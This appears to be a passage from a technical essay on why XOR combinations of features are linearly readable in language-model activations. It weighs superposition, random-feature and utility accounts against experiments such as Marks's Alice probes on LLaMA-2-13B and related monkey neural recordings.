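The limit on correlations also applies to sparse features, but it matters less for them. Suppose two independent features are each present in 1% of inputs. Their conjunction is then true in one input out of 10,000 and has a standard deviation of 0.01. A readout with a typical error of 0.1 has a squared correlation of only about 0.01 with the conjunction over all inputs. But a threshold of 1/2 still separates true from false, because its distance from both 0 and 1 is five times the typical error. Universal AND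 can therefore compute the conjunctions of far more pairs than the layer has dimensions, because small errors are acceptable on the many inputs where a conjunction is false.

### Where the accounts coincide

For a random layer acting on sparse features, the two accounts are the same calculation. Suppose each input has k active features in orthogonal directions, and two inputs have m of them in common. Their similarity is r = m/k. Two inputs with m features in common also have m(m − 1)/2 pairs in common, so

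r² = (m + 2 × number of common pairs)/k².

The kernel therefore gives the conjunction of a pair a weight of 1/(πk²), while a single feature has about 1/(2k). This is the earlier result with the number of active features k in place of the number of features n. With 10,000 sparse features and ten active, a conjunction has about 6% of the weight of a single feature. With 10,000 dense features, the XOR of a pair has about 0.006% of the weight of a single feature. Sparsity increases the relative weight of combinations because fewer features are active on any one input.

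Superposition affects this calculation only by introducing an error in r. When the feature vectors have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the similarity between two inputs with no features in common is typically 0.03 in magnitude instead of 0. Sharing one feature out of ten adds 0.1, so the error is tolerable. Hänni and colleagues regard their theorem on universal AND in random layers as similar in flavour to Rahimi and Recht's results. They see superposition as the difference, since the older results concern cases with fewer true features than dimensions.

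Newgas, whose trained networks also solved universal AND, asked whether the learned circuit was just feature superposition. The circuit closely resembles a random embedding of the inputs, since in both cases the neurons respond to the inputs in many different patterns and a dense readout combines them. Newgas offered an alternative reading of the results, that any Boolean circuit can be read linearly, with some error, from sparse features stored in superposition in sufficiently random directions. For XORs, however, the features must first pass through a nonlinearity, as they did in Newgas's networks.

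When too many features were active for the learned circuit to work well, the first-layer weights of some networks never moved away from their random starting values. These networks relied entirely on the readout, which made them random-feature models.

### Where they differ

The superposition and random-feature accounts make different predictions once training determines which features share components. In Cunningham's version of the superposition account, features should interact more when more of them are packed into the same components. In the random-feature account, by contrast, adding rare features to a layer does not change the weight of an existing pair of features, as long as the number of active features stays the same.

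| Change | Random-feature account | Superposition account |
|---|---|---|
| Features become common instead of rare | XORs stay readable if few features vary independently | XORs fade, because the network can no longer pack features together |
| The network learns more features at the same width, with equally many active | No change | XORs become easier to read |
| A researcher scrambles the trained weights | XORs survive if the single features still reach the layer | XORs fade, because the learned sharing is gone |
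| A probe looks for combinations of more variables | Weight falls by a factor of about n per variable, and some orders can vanish | Signal falls with the fraction of components that all the variables share |

The last row separates the accounts less clearly than the others because both predict fading, though at different rates. In the sparse construction for universal AND, with a connection probability of 0.05, each added variable reduces the number of shared neurons twentyfold, regardless of the number of features. In a random layer, the rate depends on how many features vary in the data, so a researcher could change it by using a narrower set of inputs.

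A further proposal is that random features are useful collectively. Gwern, a writer who commented on the experiment, compared language models to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network supplies many functions of the input and only the readout is trained. The early layers of a language model have no information about which combinations the later layers will need, so it may help to compute many in advance and discard most. The supply of XORs would then be useful even though no particular XOR has a purpose. Gwern predicted that XORs without a clear use would disappear if training pushed the network towards sparse weights, or if a second network was trained to imitate its outputs. Removing them should also make the model worse at learning from examples in its prompt, which does not follow from either of the other accounts.

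Scrambling is the easiest of these tests to run, and Marks ran it on LLaMA-2-13B. A negative result is harder to interpret in a deep network than in a single layer, because repeated random layers make all inputs look alike. Without skip connections or biases, two inputs with a similarity of 0 have a similarity of 0.32 after one random ReLU layer, 0.68 after four and 0.87 after ten. As the differences between inputs shrink, the random errors of a layer of limited width can obscure them, and the faint XOR directions become unreadable first. Skip connections slow this down. So if a probe finds no XORs in a scrambled network, the random-feature account may be wrong about the trained network, or the scrambling may have destroyed signals that a trained network preserves.

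## Evidence from language models

The Alice experiment, from January 2024, grew out of an argument about contrast-consistent search (CCS), an unsupervised method for finding a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind had found that CCS could instead find a direction that separated texts by an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed". Rohin Shah explained this by proposing that language models linearly encode the XOR of the irrelevant word and the answer given in the text. Sam Marks thought this implausible and ran experiments to refute it, but the XOR was linearly decodable in every case.

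### The Alice experiment in detail

Marks took 1,500 statements, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and their negations. Each statement and its negation had the same name in front. Marks recorded the activation vector at the final full stop in layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. He then trained probes by logistic regression on 80% of the statements and tested them on the other 20%. The probes for XORs had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on the held-out statements.

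The XOR of "contains 'not'" and "is true" has an obvious use. It equals 1 when the city is in the named country and 0 otherwise, which the model has to compute to determine whether the statement is true. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" has no such meaning, so that result is more surprising.

Because the probes had more weights than training statements, only their held-out accuracy counts as evidence. On 600 held-out statements, a probe at the 75% baseline would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so near-perfect accuracy is many standard errors above the baseline. If the labels were random, held-out accuracy would stay near 50%. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) includes such a control, in which the researchers trained probes for ambition on random labels or random embeddings in seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

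Leakage between the training and test sets cannot explain the result either. A test statement's negation may well have been in the training set, but the two statements contain the same city name and only one contains "not", so they have opposite XOR labels. A probe that memorized a label for each city would therefore misclassify the test statement.

Marks also ran a version that removes the information about "not". For this, it helps to code each property as −1 or +1. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses this coding for two other properties: whether a model's answer is correct, and whether the model judges it correct. Let s be +1 for "Alice" and −1 for "Bob", and let t be +1 if the statement contains "not" and −1 if it doesn't. The average activation vector in each condition is then

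m + s·a + t·b + st·c,

where m is the overall average, a and b are the separate effects of the name and "not", and c is the interaction. Marks subtracted the average of the negated statements from every negated statement, and did the same for the unnegated ones. This removes m and b:

| Name | Contains "not" | XOR | Average before centring | Average after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | no | 0 | m − a − b + c | −a + c |
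| Alice | no | 1 | m + a − b − c | a − c |
| Bob | yes | 1 | m − a + b − c | −a − c |
| Alice | yes | 0 | m + a + b + c | a + c |

After centring, "not" is the property that puts diagonally opposite corners in the same class, so a linear probe can no longer recover it from these averages. The XOR depends only on the sign of c. If there were no interaction, both XOR classes would consist of the same two points, a and −a, and no probe could exceed 50% accuracy. Centring therefore lowers the baseline from 75% to 50%. Marks's probes still had good accuracy on the XOR of "Alice" and "not" and on the XOR of "not" and truth.

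The centring also explains why the dispute began with CCS, which centres its data in the same way. Centring removes the direction for the answer word but leaves the XOR of that word and "banana", which CCS can then find.

The XOR was much less salient than the two properties themselves. Marks ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them. "Not" lay along the first direction and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. This is expected if the XOR is a by-product, but also under Shah's utility account, since a model should use less of its capacity for combinations that are rarely useful. The ranking therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

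Two variations gave similar results. In one, the name came at the end of the statement, and Marks read the activations there. In the other, the input was random text generated by a LLaMA model, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". The XOR of the two added words was again readable, although it has no evident use.

If each of the three pairwise XORs of "Alice", "not" and truth has its own direction, the eight conditions span at least six dimensions. A noiseless readout could then separate at least 34 of the 35 balanced dichotomies, as with a random ReLU layer. The three-way XOR is the only one it might not separate. A shattering dimensionality near 1 therefore requires only three interaction terms, rather than a separate mechanism for each dichotomy.

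### The scrambled network

Marks tested whether the XORs arise by chance in any large network by shuffling the entries of every weight array in LLaMA-2-13B along its last dimension. This destroys what the model has learned but preserves many statistical properties of the weights. Probes on the shuffled network could still detect the presence of "Alice" and "not", because a word has the same embedding (the vector that enters the first layer) every time it occurs. They could not detect whether a statement was true, and they did not beat the 75% baseline on the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

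This rules out the counting account as an explanation of the original result, because the scrambled network has as many dimensions as the trained one and the probe had as many training statements. It also counts against the simplest version of the random-feature account, which predicts readable XORs wherever the single features reach a wide nonlinear layer. The superposition, aggregation and utility accounts remain possible, since each depends on something the network learned.

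Marks concluded that the "by chance" explanation was wrong, but the test may have been biased against it. One reason, explained in the last section, is that a stack of random layers can make all inputs look alike. Another is that information about "Alice", at the start of the statement, and "not", in the middle, has to reach the final full stop, where the probe is applied. Trained attention heads can pick out the words that matter, but there is no reason to expect scrambled heads to do so, and each word may therefore supply only a small part of the mixture that reaches the full stop.

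Weak signals make the XOR harder to decode than the single features. Suppose "Alice" changes a neuron's total by u and "not" changes it by v. For a smooth nonlinearity f and small changes around a total c, the separate effects are about f′(c)u and f′(c)v, but the interaction is about f″(c)uv. If both signals become ten times weaker, the separate effects shrink by a factor of ten and the interaction by a factor of a hundred. A scrambled network could therefore lose the XOR and keep both words readable, even if its nonlinear layers mix features as well as any random layer.

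One commenter objected that random weights are the wrong comparison. On this view, training produces general-purpose representations from which a simple readout can solve many tasks, including XORs. If so, accuracy should be lower in layers before the fourteenth, because the model has had less computation to build these representations.

A fairer test of random features would scramble the weights of a single layer and feed it the trained activations from the layer below. The layer's input would then represent the words as strongly as it does in the trained model, and any XOR that became linearly decodable only after the scrambled layer would come from random mixing.

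### Attempts to repeat the result

The discussion that followed included two less successful replications. In one, a commenter put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of 100,000 Amazon product reviews and trained probes on an unnamed internal model. Accuracy was above 90% for the name and for the review's sentiment, but at most about 75% for their XOR, depending on the layer. The commenter had low confidence in this result and used a different model from the original experiment. Still, 100,000 examples are far more than a probe can memorize, and a probe can reach 75% on the XOR without any interaction between the two features.

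Product reviews also differ from city statements in ways that should affect a readout. They vary in length, topic and style, so the readout has to work despite many more changing features, and their sentiment is spread over the whole text rather than carried by a single word like "not". Another participant suspected that Marks's result depended on short, simple and uniform texts. The calculation for random layers also gives a more favourable result for uniform texts.

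The other attempt used Pythia-70m, a small open model with checkpoints saved throughout training. Probes beat the 75% baseline only in the last layer at step 16,000. With many layers and checkpoints tested, a single result above the baseline could easily be chance. Hoagy Cunningham had expected some interference in small models too. If crowding alone made XORs readable, a narrow network would be a good place to find them, although a small model also learns fewer features.

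Some of the probes on Marks's scrambled network had accuracies well below 50%, which made several readers suspicious. This was probably caused by how the data was split into training and test sets. Every statement in the full data comes with its negation, so each place name appears equally often in true and false statements. Suppose a country appears in five of each, and the training set gets all five true statements and three of the false ones. A probe may learn that the country's name indicates truth, but the two statements left for testing are false. Whenever a name appears more often in true statements in the training set, it appears more often in false ones in the test set, and vice versa, so a probe that has nothing real to learn will tend to do worse than chance. Keeping each statement and its negation on the same side of the split would prevent this.

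Marks then reran the experiment with 10,000 inputs, mainly to check that the accuracies far below 50% would disappear with more data. Each input consisted of random generated text, a likely or unlikely next token, "true" or "false", and "banana" or "shed". Marks thought a more thorough test would need features that do not correspond to single words but are still clearly readable. The product reviews had one such feature, and the XOR did not appear there.

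### Interaction terms in newer work

Later studies have measured interaction terms directly, which is more informative than the accuracy of an XOR probe. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words that belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They averaged the activation vectors of each word in each class and split every average into four parts:

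average for word i in class c = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c).

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is what the word contributes in both classes, β(c) is what the class contributes for all words, and γ(i, c) is the interaction. If the model simply added a vector for "walk" to a vector for "verb", γ would be zero. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses the same kind of decomposition for three variables, which gives three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction.

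The interaction is what remains after the other parts are accounted for, so it also includes random differences between the contexts in which a word occurs. To correct for this, Houghton and colleagues estimated the interaction separately from two halves of the data and took the dot product of the two estimates. Independent noise cancels on average, while a real interaction remains. In simulations with no interaction, the method falsely detected one about 5% of the time, which is the intended false positive rate.

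They applied it to six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three from the Pythia family and three trained on about as much text as a child encounters. The data contained 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object.

| Share of the word-and-class structure | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 4–8% | 5–10% |
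| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

The interaction's share was below 1% in the embeddings and grew from layer to layer. This fits the prediction that XORs are harder to read in early layers.

For nouns and verbs, the interaction was larger than the effect of class, but this can be consistent with the finding that XORs are less salient than basic features. The difference between two classes occupies a single direction, while the interactions of 78 words can occupy 77. If the interactions are spread evenly across those 77 directions, each has only 0.1–0.3% of the structure, less than a tenth of what the class direction has.

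An interaction helps a linear probe only if part of it lies outside the space spanned by the separate effects. For nouns and verbs, between 11% and 24% of the interaction lay inside the space spanned by the word and class effects. This is several times more than chance, but at least three quarters of the interaction lay outside. Houghton and colleagues then tested whether a probe could use that remaining part. They removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, and trained a separate probe for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. In the largest model in each of the two families, average accuracy was 90% and 94% for noun versus verb, and 80% and 84% for subject versus object. With shuffled labels, it was 50–52%.

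These results also apply to XORs. With two classes, a word's interaction as a verb is the negative of its interaction as a noun. Let g₁ and g₂ be the noun interactions of "walk" and "run". The interaction term for the pair is 2(g₁ − g₂), so a single probe can decode the label "'walk' as a noun or 'run' as a verb" if the difference between g₁ and g₂ is large enough compared with the variation between contexts.

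But "walk" and "verb" are not two arbitrary features, because "walk" has different meanings as a noun and as a verb, and different words tend to follow it. Treating the combination specially should therefore help a language model predict text, so much of this interaction is probably useful.

Houghton and colleagues also tested whether networks compute interactions that their task does not require. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on artificial languages in which they controlled every effect. In some of these languages, word and class contributed only additively to the scores of possible next words, so no interaction was needed. ReLU networks still produced an interaction distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from noise. Networks without a nonlinearity cannot produce one. The experiment comes close to the test that Cunningham proposed, and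 it confirms that interactions can arise as a by-product of training.

In the widest networks, however, the median interaction made up only 0.56% of the word-and-class structure, compared with 10–24% for nouns and verbs in the language models. This comparison is rough because interactions might build up over many layers, but it suggests that accidental mixing in a single layer accounts for little of the interaction in the language models.

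The artificial networks also count against the idea that crowding alone makes XORs easier to read. Narrower layers contained less of the interaction and forced more of it into the directions of the word and class effects, where it is less useful to a probe. Most of the languages included a real interaction, so part of this trend reflects a narrow layer's limited capacity.

Late layers have an additional source of interactions. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) modelled activations as a sum of contributions from the current task and the current token, but this sum did not fit the last layers well. Including the language model's scores for possible next tokens as a third contribution removed essentially all of the late interaction. The researchers concluded that it was part of computing the prediction, not a genuine interaction between task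 and token. A linear probe can still use the prediction to read combinations of task and token, because the prediction depends on both together. The finding supports the aggregation account, in which probes exploit features that the network computes for other purposes.

### Words bound to roles

A model also forms conjunctions, in a more structured way, when it tracks which word fills which position. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that activations encode pairs of a filler, such as "actor", and a role, such as "subject". Each filler and each role has a vector, and the model represents a pair by multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's. If "actor" is (1, 2) and "subject" is (3, 1), the products are 3, 1, 6 and 2. The model adds these lists for all the pairs in a sentence, and a linear map turns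 the sum into an activation vector.

Every pair is a conjunction, because "actor as subject" has a different vector from "actor as object". The model doesn't need to learn each conjunction separately, since it can reuse the same vector for "actor" in every role. In an exploratory test, the fitted formula generalized to pairs absent from its training data.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to three language models and three sentence-embedding models, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. In the language models, they read activations at the full stop, as Marks did. The formula explained more than 90% of the variance in the embedding models and more than 60% in the language models. Linear probes calculated from the fitted formula, without training on labels, were about as accurate as trained ones.

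For sentences this simple, the subject, verb and object completely determine the activation vector. The formula adds one contribution for each of the three, so the variance it leaves unexplained must come from interactions between the words or from an imperfect fit. In the language models, this could be as much as 40% of the variance.

Whether binding could explain the Alice result depends on what the model binds together. If "Alice" fills a speaker role and "not" fills a separate role, their vectors add and a linear probe can't read the XOR. If the model instead binds what someone says to the person who says it, there are four possible pairs, "not" or no "not" with Alice or Bob. Their vectors are linearly independent as long as the two filler vectors are independent and the two role vectors are as well, so a linear probe could read all 16 dichotomies. Keeping track of who said what is useful,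 so this would be a utility explanation. It fits the variation with "true" and "banana" less well, because neither word has an obvious role in relation to the other.

### Do trained networks meet the premises?

Real features are often correlated, and related ones can have directions that are far from orthogonal, whereas the argument from superposition starts from many sparse features along nearly orthogonal directions. In the word-list autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, words with related meanings formed clusters, and the months formed a circle. The clusters weakened when the researchers gave the network more dimensions, but returned when they penalized large weights. The penalty favours clusters because projecting 10,000 features onto the 1,000 directions in which the data vary most requires a total squared weight of only about 1,000, while keeping the features apart and filtering out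 the interference requires about 10,000.

Features can be readable even when their vectors are far from orthogonal. Garg and colleagues prove this by adding the same long vector to every feature vector. If the shared part is three times as long as the part unique to each feature, any two feature vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, or an angle of 26 degrees. A readout direction orthogonal to the shared part is unaffected by it and recovers each feature as before. The margin is smaller, however, because the unique part is only about a third as long as the full vector.

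The loss of near-orthogonality only slightly weakens the claim that single features are readable. The clustering of related features is a bigger problem for the claim about arbitrary combinations. If related features share directions and components, interactions should be strongest between them, as with "December" and "Christmas", and weaker between unrelated features, such as "Alice" and "not". When a network uses correlations to pack its features, the packing also works much like a linear projection, which creates no interaction terms. However, correlations reduce the number of features that vary independently, which makes XORs easier to read in a random layer. Prieto and colleagues studied autoencoders trained on word lists, so it is uncertain how strongly these effects apply inside a language model.

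The mechanism also requires components that respond to both features, and recent work on individual neurons casts doubt on how common these are. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons can be understood one at a time, and estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. This is hard to reconcile with the dense solution to universal AND, in which every neuron responds to every feature without a discernible pattern.

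It counts less against weaker forms of sharing. If only a tenth of the neurons in a layer are available to mix two features, a readout that averages over them has about three times as much noise relative to its signal as it would if all of them were, and a probe can still work with that much noise when the inputs are uniform. A neuron with one main job can also have small weights on many other features, as in the toy network that computed 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. The estimate also treats positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron that uses one sign for each of two features counts as clean, even though the two features can interact in it.

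*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This bears more directly on the mechanism, because "Alice" and "not" can interact in a neuron only if both affect it on the same input. But two unrelated sparse features seldom occur together in ordinary text, so a neuron could respond to both and still rarely have to combine them. In Marks's data, however, a quarter of all statements contain both "Alice" and "not". Settling the question would require recording the neurons' activations on those statements and measuring how much of the interaction passes through them.

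Neither finding applies to attention heads, Cunningham's main example, which can create interactions even if every neuron in the network has a single function.

Trained neurons also differ from random ones, which matters for the random-feature account. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found that independently trained language models develop similar response patterns along individual coordinates of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Purely random mixing would instead differ from one model to the next. One possible reason for the similarity is that each coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons whose responses are themselves similar across models. But the effects were subtle, and the paper suggests that language models are closer to mixed selectivity than vision networks are. Trained language models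 therefore seem to allow the mixing that the superposition account needs, but less of it, and less evenly distributed, than the mathematical constructions assume.

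## Whether such probes generalize to new conditions

If a language model makes the XOR of almost any two features linearly readable, a probe trained to read one feature should often fail when another feature changes. Sam Marks made this argument when publishing the Alice experiment. In practice, many probes keep working on data unlike their training data. XORs can be linearly readable without making these probes fail if they are less salient than the features they combine, and a short calculation shows how much less salient they must be.

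Cross-condition generalization is a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training. For eight conditions, Bernardi and colleagues trained a linear decoder on three conditions from each side of a balanced dichotomy and tested it on the remaining two. They averaged the accuracy over all 16 choices of test conditions.

Ordinary held-out accuracy is a weaker test, because every condition appears in both the training and test data. In the Alice experiment, for example, a lookup table with one entry per condition could have passed it. If the eight conditions had random, unrelated activation vectors, a probe could read all 35 balanced dichotomies with little noise, but its cross-condition accuracy would average 50%.

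### Marks's argument

Suppose someone trains a probe for positive sentiment on movie reviews and then applies it to product reviews. The XOR of "positive" and "about a product" has the same value as "positive" on every movie review, so both fit the training labels perfectly, but they disagree on every product review.

Marks pointed out that logistic regression will learn a mixture of the two directions, rather than picking one at random and getting everything right or everything wrong. If both are equally salient, they cancel on the product reviews and the accuracy is 50%. Researchers usually see accuracy decline gradually as the data become less like the training data, even though any two datasets differ in some feature, which suggests that probes should hardly ever transfer.

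Rohin Shah saw the problem as an ordinary spurious correlation, since the XOR matches the label throughout training. Marks agreed that one could describe it that way, but doubted that the usual remedy, more varied training data, would work, because there are too many Boolean functions of unwanted features to control for.

### How much of the signal survives

Let s be +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and let t be −1 for movies and +1 for products. As in the centring experiment, the average activation vector in each condition is

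m + s·a + t·b + st·c,

where a is the effect of sentiment, b the effect of the topic and c their interaction. Assume for now that a, b and c are at right angles and that the noise is equal in all directions.

On movie reviews, the two class averages are m − b + (a − c) and m − b − (a − c), so the best readout direction is a − c. On product reviews, sentiment moves the activations by a + c instead. The probe's signal there is

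(a − c)·(a + c) = |a|² − |c|²,

compared with |a|² + |c|² in training. The ratio of the two is the share of the margin that survives.

| Length of c relative to a | Share of margin that survives | Accuracy on the new condition, if 99% in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% |
| 1/4 | 88% | 98% |
| 1/2 | 60% | 92% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | −60% | 8% |

Marks's argument applies to the case in the fourth row. Shah anticipated the third row's case in a reply to Marks, suggesting that if the activations for the basic feature are twice as large, the probe can still classify every input correctly, though with somewhat less confidence.

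Suppose the XOR direction c is half as long as the sentiment direction a, and the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of |a|/5. A probe for the XOR is then 99.4% accurate, but a sentiment probe trained only on movie reviews is still 99.96% accurate on product reviews. An almost perfect XOR probe is therefore no reason to expect other probes to fail to generalize.

The assumption of equal noise matters. If c is half as long as a and has half the noise, both directions are equally reliable in training. The most accurate probe then gives them equal influence, and its signal on product reviews is zero.

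A penalty on large weights works against this, because reading a faint direction requires large weights. Newgas made a similar point about the dense circuit for universal AND, in which two features divide the neurons into four classes. The readout of the four class averages has a norm of about 6.8 for a single feature and 16.3 for the XOR, so a regularized probe should favour the single feature. This ratio of 2.4 rises to 3.5 if each neuron has its own weight. Newgas notes that the preference can reverse in some settings if the penalty applies to the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares.

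More varied training data also help. If each class is half movie reviews and half product reviews, c cancels from the difference between the class averages. If only 10% of the reviews in each class are about products and c is as long as a, a readout along this difference has a signal of 0.2|a|² on product reviews, compared with zero when the training data include no product reviews.

### Many features changing at once

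Product reviews differ from movie reviews in more than one way. If many context features are constant in training and all of them flip in the test data, the signal is |a|² minus the sum of the interactions' squared lengths. A hundred interactions, each a tenth the length of a, cancel it completely, even though each XOR has only 1% of the variance of the basic feature.

If only some of the hundred features flip, the other interactions still help the probe. After ten flips, 90% of the margin survives, and after fifty, 50% does. Marks considered such a gradual decline hard to reconcile with widespread XORs.

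A wide layer of random ReLU neurons without biases behaves similarly. Suppose its input has many equally strong features with values −1 and +1. About half the neurons are active on any input, and a feature affects the output only through those. A readout trained in one context therefore relies on the neurons active in that context, some of which become inactive in a new one. If the angle between the two inputs is θ degrees, a fraction 1 − θ/180 of these neurons stays active, and the readout keeps the same fraction of its margin. Flipping a tenth of the features changes the angle by 37 degrees and leaves 80% of the margin. Flipping half leaves 50%, and flipping all leaves none. So random mixing can make XORs linearly decodable while probes for single features still transfer to moderately different inputs.

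### Failures without an XOR

A probe can also fail because its threshold is wrong for the new condition. If b is not at right angles to the readout direction, the change of topic shifts both classes along that direction. With no interaction, the shift is 2a·b, and the average of one class crosses the threshold if the shift's magnitude exceeds |a|². When a and b have the same length, this happens if the angle between them is below 60 degrees or above 120. Typical overlaps in superposition are far too small to cause this.

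In Newgas's four-class example, the threshold is the main problem. Suppose a readout for feature A is the difference between the class averages with B absent, scaled to give 0 without A and 1 with A, with a threshold of 0.5. When B is present, the same readout gives about 0.48 without A and 1.35 with A. The gap between the classes is still 87% of its original size, but inputs without A now lie just below the threshold, and noise would push nearly half of them across it.

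Many researchers therefore report AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC doesn't change if a shift affects both classes' scores equally, but it falls below 0.5 if the signal reverses.

### Truth and negation in language models

Marks found that in LLaMA-2-13B, a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred less reliably to statements with it. The calculation suggests that the difference comes from how salient each XOR is. The model needs the XOR of truth and "not" to judge a statement, so that XOR's direction should be salient, whereas the XOR of truth and "Alice" has no comparable use.

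The two strengths can be measured directly. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses a true and a false version of each fact, in both affirmative and negated form. Subtracting the average of the false statements from the average of the true ones gives one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated statements. In the notation above, these are 2(a − c) and 2(a + c), so their sum is proportional to the general truth direction a, and their difference is proportional to c.

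Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked both directions through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the interaction direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. With these shares, the formula predicts a reversed signal, and in layers 4–10, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, each direction accounted for about 33%, the point at which the formula's prediction changes sign. In the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more of the variance than the interaction direction, and the probes transferred well.

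Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, or whether the statement is negated. But polarity alone cannot separate true affirmative statements from false ones, since they all have the same polarity. The early layers seem to encode whether the city and country match, which is the XOR of truth and polarity, and later layers combine this with "not" to give truth. In this case the XOR is the more basic variable.

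The same reversal appears with comparisons of numbers. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports that a probe trained on "larger than" statements classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly in LLaMA-2-13B, and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter version. The probe's readout direction was the difference between class averages, as in the calculation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a decoder given only the wording gets 0%, because the order of numbers that makes a "larger than" statement true makes a "smaller than" statement false.

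Training probes on both kinds of statement fixed much of the problem. Marks and Tegmark found that these probes were more than 95% accurate in both models, even on statements about Spanish–English translation. They also found that probes generally transferred better in larger models. Bao and colleagues similarly proposed in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe. The formula implies this, since the lengths of a and c are properties of the activations.

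Other failures are harder to attribute to XORs. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another, but a probe trained on a dataset of "expectation-inverted" lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general truth direction existed even though training on some narrower datasets didn't find it. Similarly, in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one question-answering benchmark scored 0.18–0.47 on a test of hallucinations, while probes fitted to that test reached 0.99. Either an interaction or an ordinary correlation in the training data could produce such results. For example, Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained to recognize probable text classified true statements well in some datasets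 and worse than chance in others, depending on whether the true statements were also the probable ones.

### Decoding and transfer in monkeys

Brain recordings show that many decodable dichotomies and good transfer can occur together. Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys to respond to each of four images by either releasing a button or continuing to hold it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning, reversing the correct response to every image. The four images and two sets of rules, or contexts, made eight conditions. After a switch, the monkeys performed better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they were not relearning each image separately.

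The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. They analysed activity just before an image appeared, when the activity still carried information about the previous trial, and again afterwards.

| Area | Shattering dimensionality before the image | Variables that transferred | Shattering dimensionality after the image | Variables that transferred |
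|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.70 | Context, reward | 0.88 | Context, reward, response |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | 0.75 | Context, reward, response | 0.89 | Reward, response |
| Anterior cingulate | 0.74 | Context, reward, response | 0.88 | Reward, response; context very weakly |

Nearly all 35 dichotomies could be decoded in every area, but few of the decoders transferred to new conditions. The simulated boxes matched the measured transfer of context, reward and response, but all had a lower shattering dimensionality than the recordings.

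Bernardi and colleagues explain the combination with a distorted square. When the four conditions lie at the corners of a square, probes for both variables transfer, but the variables' XOR is not linearly separable. Moving the corners out of the plane by a moderate amount makes the XOR separable while keeping each variable's direction nearly parallel across conditions. In the formula, the interaction c is then shorter than a and b but longer than the noise.

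The gap between decoding and transfer was clearest in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. After the image appeared, a decoder trained on all conditions identified the context with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalization was at chance. The monkeys needed the context to respond correctly, so a variable can be useful even when its representation doesn't transfer. The researchers suggest that the brain has to mix context nonlinearly with the image to choose a response, which would weaken transfer.

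When the monkeys made errors, cross-condition generalization for context, measured before the image appeared, was 0.07 to 0.11 lower, depending on the area. Ordinary decoding was an estimated 0.05 to 0.07 lower. This drop was not significant, but its uncertainty was about three times as large, so the data do not show that ordinary decoding was unaffected.

Transfer can also reveal differences that accuracy does not. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, compared two monkeys that performed a task equally well. A visual cue told them either to repeat their last choice or to switch. Most dichotomies were decodable in both animals while the cue was visible, but the decoder for the cue's shape transferred to new conditions in one monkey, and the decoder for the rule did in the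 other. This led the researchers to re-examine the monkeys' reaction times, where they found a corresponding difference.

### How learning changes the balance

Wójcik and colleagues tracked both measures while two monkeys learned an XOR task from scratch. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape on a screen, and received a reward only for blue squares and green diamonds. The researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons in total, starting from the first session.

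At first, colour, shape and their XOR were all decodable, and the neurons' preferences resembled random mixing. As the monkeys learned, colour and shape became harder to decode and shattering dimensionality fell. Decoding of the XOR stayed about the same, but its cross-condition generalization rose strongly. By the formula, once the XOR is the most salient variable, its decoder should generalize to new conditions, unlike those for colour and shape. In the researchers' model of a population tuned only to the XOR, decoders for colour and shape did worse than chance on new conditions.

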